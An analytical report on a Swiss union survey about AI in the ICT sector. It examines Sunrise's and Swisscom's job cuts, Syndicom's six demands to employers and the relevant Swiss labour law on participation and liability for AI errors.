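In its September announcement, quoted in La Télé's *Sunrise se restructure* (2026), Sunrise mentioned technology only in general terms. ICTjournal's *Sunrise précise la place de l’IA dans son plan de restructuration (update)* (2026) reports that three weeks later the company named AI as one of several tools for changing the way it operates, which is not the same as saying that AI is replacing 450 people. Bilanz's *KI-Stellenabbau von Sunrise lässt Belegschaft zittern* (2026) went further and called the cuts "KI-Stellenabbau", or AI job cuts, in its headline.

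Staff at Sunrise's headquarters in Opfikon, where about 1,750 people work, told reporters they feared for jobs in IT projects, marketing and financial control. Sunrise disputed that the cuts would be concentrated there. It had said from the start that it would largely spare shops, sales and customer service, and spare apprentices entirely.

Sunrise largely spared customer service, one of the areas where AI can most readily take over work, so it is hard to see the plan as simple replacement by AI. The fears about cuts in marketing and financial control fit the models of AI exposure better, since Avenir Suisse places communications specialists and business economists in the group at risk. But those fears remain unconfirmed because Sunrise hasn't published a breakdown of the cuts by occupation.

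Sunrise uses AI in ways that reduce the need for staff. Its chief executive, André Krause, said that the mobile brand CHmobile runs with only "two or three employees", because it sells mostly online and has largely automated its customer service. Sunrise also used AI to design and produce the last two advertising campaigns for Yallo, another of its brands. Redundancy figures don't include jobs that a brand like CHmobile would once have needed but never created.

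#### What the consultation changed

After talks with Syndicom and the elected staff representatives, Sunrise reduced its planned job cuts from up to 450 to 358. Inside IT's *Sunrise streicht weniger Stellen als geplant* (2026) also describes improvements to the social plan, the agreed measures for people who lose their jobs. Depending on age and length of service, they can stay employed for up to another twelve months, and in some cases longer. For the first time, Sunrise also offered employees in selected areas the chance to leave voluntarily on the terms of the social plan.

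The reduction of 92, from a maximum of 450 to 358, is about a fifth. It may overstate what the talks achieved, because companies can open a consultation with a higher figure than they expect to need. According to Hediger's *Sunrise schliesst Konsultationsverfahren ab*, the 358 are compulsory redundancies and don't include voluntary departures, so the total number of people leaving could be higher. Hediger also reports that Sunrise credits the lower number to proposals from Syndicom and the staff representatives.

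Syndicom welcomed the result and said the employees' efforts had paid off. La Télé's *Sunrise réduit son plan de restructuration et supprime 358 postes* (2026) reports that the union still called the cuts painful for everyone affected and hoped they would be the last at Sunrise.

Sunrise cut 505 posts in 2026, roughly one in six, including 147 redundancies in February. The larger round of cuts came after the survey closed in May, so it can't explain why 68% of respondents think more often about their professional future. The February cuts may have contributed for respondents who work at Sunrise.

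#### How much of it was AI

Sunrise hasn't said how many of the posts AI will replace. In Inside IT's *Sunrise will Stellenabbau vollzogen haben* (2026), Krause lists the use of technology after clearer priorities and responsibilities. He also says the company dropped 30% to 40% of the projects planned for the following year because it had worked on too many things that didn't produce the expected results. People working on dropped projects could lose their jobs without AI taking over their work.

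Sunrise's revenue also fell by 1.2% in the third quarter, mainly because of pressure on the fixed-line business. The company expects the reorganisation to save 70 million francs a year from 2028, after one-off costs of about 56 million. A company in this position might well have cut jobs even without generative AI.

AI may still have made the cuts larger, or allowed Sunrise to make them with less risk to its service. Finding out would require knowing what work the 505 people did and who or what does that work now. If the work has stopped, the cause is the company's change of priorities. If it continues with AI and fewer people, AI made at least part of the cut possible. If a supplier abroad does it, the cause is outsourcing.

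Syndicom reports in *Strengthening job security at Swisscom!* that it handed in a petition with 1,585 signatures. The petition calls for more jobs in Switzerland, enough customer-service staff there, and training and prospects for all employees. The emphasis on Switzerland suggests that some Swisscom employees worry at least as much about their work moving abroad as about losing it to AI.

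## The union's demands and the employers' answers

Syndicom published a list of demands to employers in the ICT sectors along with the study. The German version, *Forderungskatalog zu den Auswirkungen von künstlicher Intelligenz an Arbeitgebende in den ICT-Branchen*, contains six demands. The table pairs each with the closest survey result.

| Demand | What the union asks for | Closest survey result |
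|---|---|---|
| Participation | Strong rights for employees, staff representatives and unions when companies introduce and use AI | 74% consider employee participation important, 71% the involvement of the social partners |
| Jobs and working conditions | Relief such as shorter working hours, and measures in social plans for jobs lost to AI | 46% report higher work intensity |
| Data protection | Clear rules on employees' personal data in collective agreements and company policies | None |
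| AI errors | No personal responsibility unless the employee had the time, the information and a realistic chance to check the result | 44% are more often unsure whether results contain errors |
| Training | A right to training, with enough working time and money | 56% want practical workshops, 40% a fixed time budget |
| Productivity gains | A fair share for employees | 52% report higher productivity |

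Syndicom's English PDF has only five of the six demands, omitting the one on AI errors. The Italian version, *Richieste relative all'impatto dell'intelligenza artificiale rivolte ai datori di lavoro*, omits it too. This looks like an oversight, because the union's English web page, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence in the ICT Sectors*, has all six, and the agency reports on Swissinfo and in Corriere del Ticino also mention the demand on errors. The omission could still matter at an international company, where a manager abroad may read only the PDF.

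Syndicom writes that it developed the demands from the findings, but at least two of them are older. *Régulation de l'intelligence artificielle (IA) en Suisse* (2025), a resolution for the union's congress in June 2025, called for stronger participation rights ten months before the survey opened. The union's mission statement had already opposed a one-sided distribution of productivity gains. The survey could still have supported or weakened these demands.

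### Training and participation have the clearest support

The demand for training fits the survey results best, because respondents said directly what they would like from their employer. The case for it also doesn't depend on whether AI caused the rise in work intensity. But respondents who want a workshop don't necessarily want an enforceable right to one, and the survey had no question about such a right.

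Syndicom wants this right especially for apprentices and people starting their careers. The survey provides little information about them because only about five apprentices took part. The union also wants employers to support vocational and higher education to meet their own need for skilled staff. This argument concerns the labour market, on which the survey has no data. Ecoplan found some requests for certified training in the open answers. A certificate helps an employee who has to look for another job, because a new employer can't easily check what she learned by trying out tools.

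On participation, the survey shows a clear wish but not a lack, because it had no question about what employees can already do.

Ecoplan also cites *Collective Agency in Leading Change* (2025), a report by the Swiss universities ZHAW, EHL and HEG Arc on organisational change in general, not AI. According to the report, change can be harder when it affects people's professional identity and their sense of being good at their job, and taking part can help bring their experience into the new process. This could well apply to a programmer who used to be proud of writing code and now mostly checks it.

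### Shorter hours don't slow the work down

Syndicom argues for shorter working hours on the grounds that work has intensified. The 46% who reported higher intensity and the other answers on pressure give it a reason to ask for relief. But the published report contains no question about working hours, so it doesn't show whether respondents would choose a shorter week over higher pay, more colleagues or lower targets.

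A shorter week can make the problem worse. If an employee's hours fall from 40 to 36 and she keeps all her tasks, she has to work about 11% faster. To avoid this, the company also has to reduce her workload, either by hiring someone or by doing less.

The share of the productivity gains that the union demands could pay for the shorter week. If AI lets an employee produce 10% more per hour, the employer could cut the employee's hours by up to about 9% at the same weekly pay and still get the same output for its money, not counting the cost of the tools.

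| What happens to the gain | Hours a week | Output | Monthly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company keeps it | 40 | +10% | Unchanged |
| Shorter week | 36.4 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Higher pay | 40 | +10% | +10% |
| Half the output gain forgone | 38 | +4.5% | +4.5% |

In the second row, the whole gain goes into free time, which leaves nothing for a pay rise. The two demands therefore compete for the same money, and the union doesn't say which it would put first. The employee in the second row still produces 10% more per hour. If that takes more effort, her days are as tiring as before, but she has more time to recover.

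Negotiators can't tell from the survey how large the gain is, because 52% is only the share of people who reported one. Danish chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time in 2024, which would be enough to shorten the working week by a little over an hour. Newer tools may save much more. An employer could also answer that it needs the gain to lower its prices or make up for falling revenue, as Sunrise might, and the survey provides no evidence on that.

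The other half of this demand concerns social plans. Swiss law already requires a company with at least 250 employees to negotiate one if it wants to dismiss 30 or more people within 30 days, whatever the reason. Special measures for jobs lost to AI would therefore matter most in smaller companies and smaller rounds of cuts. They would also give employers and unions a reason to dispute why a job was cut. If jobs lost to AI had brought better settlements than jobs lost to falling sales, Sunrise and the union would have had to argue over each of the 505 posts cut in 2026. Good terms for everyone made redundant would avoid these disputes.

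### Who answers for a mistake the AI made

Syndicom accepts that employees can be responsible for AI errors, but only if they had a fair chance to find them. Ecoplan reasons similarly, writing that "human control" leaves practical questions open: who checks, what they need to know, how much time they have and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

About a third of respondents, and 44% of those in IT, check, correct or assess AI results, so the issue affects many people. The survey had no question about whether an employer had ever blamed them for an AI mistake, or whether they feared this would happen. The demand is based more on how the work has changed than on any reported case.

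In a hypothetical example, a support agent sends 60 AI-drafted replies a day and needs two minutes to check each one properly, or two hours in total. If her employer allowed her only one hour, the union's rule would make the employer bear the risk for the mistakes she had no time to find. That would give the company a reason to include checking time when it sets targets. At the software company studied by He and colleagues, the share of code changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as output doubled.

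Under the Swiss Code of Obligations, employees are liable for damage they cause intentionally or through negligence. The care an employer can expect depends partly on the risks of the job and the employee's training. A court could probably consider a lack of time for checking even without a new rule. A clause in the collective agreement would still help, because most employees would rather know in advance what they are liable for than learn it in court.

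To prove that the agent had two minutes for each reply, the company would need to record how long each draft was open on her screen, which is the kind of employee data the union wants to restrict. A rule based on the targets the company sets would be easier to apply, because both sides can check those targets without recording what each person does.

### The demand on employee data has no survey result behind it

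Syndicom writes that AI is increasingly using employees' personal data. The survey can't confirm this, because Ecoplan asked mainly about the data employees enter into AI tools, not about how companies process data on their staff.

The survey gives some indirect evidence of where the issue could arise. In contact centres, 58% of respondents work with software in which AI runs in the background, compared with 44% in both telecoms and IT. Such software includes automatic summaries and ticketing, which necessarily process what employees say or do. A recording used to summarise a call can also be used to assess the agent. The managers in the survey rarely use AI to assess performance, so this may not be common yet.

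Under existing law, an employer may process data about an employee only if the data concerns the employee's suitability for the job or is necessary for the employment contract. An ordinance under the Labour Act also prohibits systems meant to monitor employees' behaviour at work. It is unclear how this applies to a system that a company introduces for quality control but that also shows which employees speak too slowly. The companies Ecoplan interviewed disagreed about such uses, and their disagreement supports the case for clear rules more strongly than the survey percentages do.

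### How the union's summary compares with the data

In its list of demands, Syndicom sums up the study in three claims, and all three go further than the published results.

The first claim is that requirements are "continually increasing". Most activity ratings showed no change, however, and a survey held once can't show a continual rise. Respondents most often reported higher demands in AI development (39%), law and data protection (35%), data management (33%) and IT security (32%). AI development is the only one of the 23 activities in which more people reported higher demands than unchanged ones.

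The claim has some basis, however. It would have been accurate to say that demands have risen more often than they have fallen. More respondents reported higher demands than lower ones in 18 of 22 activities, excluding team leadership, whose figures are doubtful. The exceptions are communication and marketing, data analysis, documentation and technical support. Many of the differences are small, and the same people rated several activities, but the direction is fairly consistent. About half of the respondents also said that solving complex problems had become more important.

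The second claim is that half of the respondents find the rising pressure to perform and adapt a burden. No published survey item uses this wording. The closest items range from about a third of respondents (stress from technological change) to 46% (higher work intensity).

Syndicom may have combined two of the statements, since pressure to deliver faster is a kind of pressure to perform, and stress from technological change comes from having to adapt. About 42% agreed with the first statement and 33% with the second, so between 42% and 75% agreed with at least one. That share would be half if a quarter of all respondents agreed with both, which is quite possible. In that case the union should say that it combined them, because "half feel at least one of these pressures" is a weaker claim than "half feel burdened by both".

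The third claim is that AI often makes employees worry about their jobs. The 68% who think more often about their professional future can't support this, since the question didn't separate worry from interest. Ecoplan mentions a few open-ended answers about job security, and many managers are dealing with fears in their teams, but the study doesn't show how many employees are worried.

The summary is also one-sided. It describes productivity as progress "for companies" and strain as the result for employees, although employees said in the survey that they had become more productive, and many also felt more confident or enjoyed their work more. The list of demands and the key findings on the union's web page omit all three of these results.

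#### The union's best case

Syndicom could make a strong argument without exaggerating any figure. Frequent AI users were more likely than people who use AI less than once a week to agree with each of the nine statements that describe a strain, including doubts about internal rules and the two statements on rest.

| More often since AI became more important | Frequent users | Less than once a week |
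|---|---|---|
| Unsure about internal rules | 37% | 31% |
| Line between work and leisure blurred | 27% | 15% |
| Too little time for breaks | 25% | 19% |

The right-hand column covers only 36 people, so chance alone could explain several of the gaps. The same people also gave all nine answers, and some may be more inclined to complain than others. Still, if AI use had nothing to do with strain, at least a few of the gaps would probably go the other way. The representative German survey, which did not recruit through a union, found the same link for work intensity.

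The most frequent AI users are also under more pressure. This doesn't prove that AI causes the strain, since people who are already busy may turn to AI. But an employer can ask these workers what would help without knowing which came first.

### From "intensità" to "workload"

Most of the public learned of the study from short news reports, which changed some of its findings. The English agency text on Swissinfo changes work intensity to "growing workload". It otherwise follows the Italian text in Corriere del Ticino almost sentence by sentence, so the change probably arose in translation. Both texts also refer to ever-increasing pressure, which is closer to the union's wording than to Ecoplan's, and neither mentions that most ratings showed unchanged demands.

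The two trade magazines did report this. Netzwoche writes that the majority saw no change in demands, and Swiss IT Magazine that only 20% of respondents spoke of higher ones, although the 20% is a share of ratings, not of respondents. Both made smaller mistakes elsewhere. Netzwoche writes that 44% are "häufig" (often) unsure about errors in AI results, but the survey statement was about being unsure more often than before, and it covered people's own results as well. Someone whose doubts went from once a year to once a month could agree with it without often being unsure.

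Swiss IT Magazine also attributes a closing passage about clear rules, suitable tools and practical training to Syndicom, but the words come from Ecoplan's conclusion. The passage gives the researchers' view of what companies need, though it sounds like a moderate version of the union's demands. It doesn't mention shorter hours or sharing gains.

### What Swisscom and Sunrise replied

At the presentation in Bern on 4 September, Anne-Thérèse Morel of Swisscom said the company uses AI according to clear principles on data protection, ethics and governance, and invests in training, retraining and a socially sustainable transition. Andreas Gertsch of Sunrise said employees should be free to experiment with new technology, and need a critical mindset to assess the results and use them responsibly. Representatives of Microsoft also attended, but neither Swissinfo nor Corriere del Ticino quotes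 them.

Both speakers came closest to the union on training. Gertsch's point also fits the survey, in which 87% learn by trying things out. But a support agent with a queue of callers can make little use of the freedom to experiment unless her employer sets time aside for it, and the reports don't mention any employer promising to do so.

Morel's reply covers data protection in general terms, whereas the union wants rights that employees can invoke and duties that companies have to fulfil. A company can change its own principles when it chooses, but it can only change a collective agreement together with the unions. The agency reports contain no reply from either company on shorter hours, a share of the gains or responsibility for errors. That doesn't mean the companies rejected these demands, since short news reports leave out a lot and a company is unlikely to open pay negotiations at a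 public event.

According to Swissinfo, all participants agreed that dialogue between the social partners is essential as long as there is no specific legislation. They want this dialogue to produce shared rules and transparency within companies. The union and the employers can easily agree on this because it doesn't settle the harder question of whether the rules end up in a contract.

Employers have a reasonable objection to detailed clauses, since a rule about a particular chatbot could be out of date before the agreement expires. Rules about procedure should last longer. For example, an agreement could require employers to consult staff before introducing a system that analyses their calls, or to review targets six months after a new tool arrives. Syndicom's demands are general enough to allow either kind of rule.

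### What the law gives employees

The Participation Act of 1993 gives employees of private companies rights to information and consultation. In companies with at least 50 employees, staff can elect representatives. Ecoplan notes that employees hold these rights directly where there are no representatives. The employer must give representatives timely and full information about everything they need to know for their task, and must tell them at least once a year how the state of the business affects jobs.

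Employees have a further say on four subjects: health and safety, the transfer of a business to a new owner, mass redundancies, and the company's pension scheme. AI isn't on the list, but a union could argue that a tool which speeds up work is a matter of health protection, and in some cases that seems convincing. The argument would be harder to make for a tool that only drafts emails.

A right to be consulted also gives staff representatives much less power than a right of joint decision. Suppose a company wants AI to analyse every customer call. If the representatives have only a right to information, the company has to tell them. If they have a right to be consulted, it has to hear them first and give reasons if it doesn't follow their advice. They could stop the system only if they had a right of joint decision.

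Collective agreements in the ICT sectors provide for joint decisions on some matters. Ecoplan doesn't list them by company, so its account doesn't show whether staff at Swisscom or Sunrise can veto an AI system.

A collective agreement generally binds only the employers who sign it or belong to an association that does, unless the authorities extend it to a whole industry. Employees of a small software firm may therefore gain nothing from a good clause in Swisscom's agreement. Sunrise's agreement runs until the end of 2028, and until then the union needs the company's consent to add anything on AI. Swiss law also prohibits both sides from taking industrial action over matters that a current agreement regulates.

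#### No Swiss AI Act for now

On 12 February 2025, the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, decided that the country should ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but it doesn't plan a comprehensive law like the EU's AI Act. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it leaves states considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies. The AI Act is more specific about work. It treats AI systems that evaluate employees or allocate their tasks as high-risk, and once those rules apply, employers will have to inform staff before using such systems.

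The Federal Council asked for a draft of the necessary changes to Swiss law by the end of 2026. Cantons, parties and associations then comment on the draft before it goes to parliament. In its 2025 resolution, Syndicom expected the draft to take at least two years and thought another two could pass before the law changed. By that estimate, nothing would change before 2029, by which time the current Sunrise agreement will have expired. In September 2026, the speakers in Bern said specific legislation was still lacking.

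Syndicom supports dialogue, but the resolution also called for regulation that would make those responsible for AI account for its use. For the next few years, a collective agreement is a quicker way to get binding rules than a law.

### Restructuring came first

Since the presentation, job cuts have provided an earlier test of the employers' statements than any AI clause could. At Sunrise, Syndicom took part in the consultation that ended with 358 redundancies and better terms in the social plan. The better terms partly meet the union's demand on job losses, and they apply whether or not AI caused the redundancies.

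Netzwoche's *Swisscom verlagert KI-Beratung in Tochtergesellschaft* (2026) reports that Swisscom will bring its AI, software and data consulting for business customers together in a subsidiary, Swisscom Digital Technology, from April 2027. 570 employees will move there. The business customer division will keep areas such as cloud services, cybersecurity and the operation of AI platforms.

There will apparently be job cuts too, but Swisscom hasn't said how many. A spokesperson said a social plan will cover those who lose their jobs. Where possible, the company wants to move people into other work or open positions internally, or rely on retirements and voluntary departures. This is roughly what Morel's "socially sustainable transition" would look like in practice, though outsiders can't judge how far these measures go without knowing the number of cuts.

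The collective agreement also matters for the 570 employees, who advise other companies on AI. If their move counts as the transfer of a business, Swisscom has to inform staff representatives beforehand, and consult them if it plans measures that affect employees. The new employer then has to honour an existing collective agreement for one year, unless the agreement ends sooner. After that, the employees' terms depend on whether the subsidiary has its own agreement or joins Swisscom's. That question is likely to be more pressing for them than a general clause on new technology.
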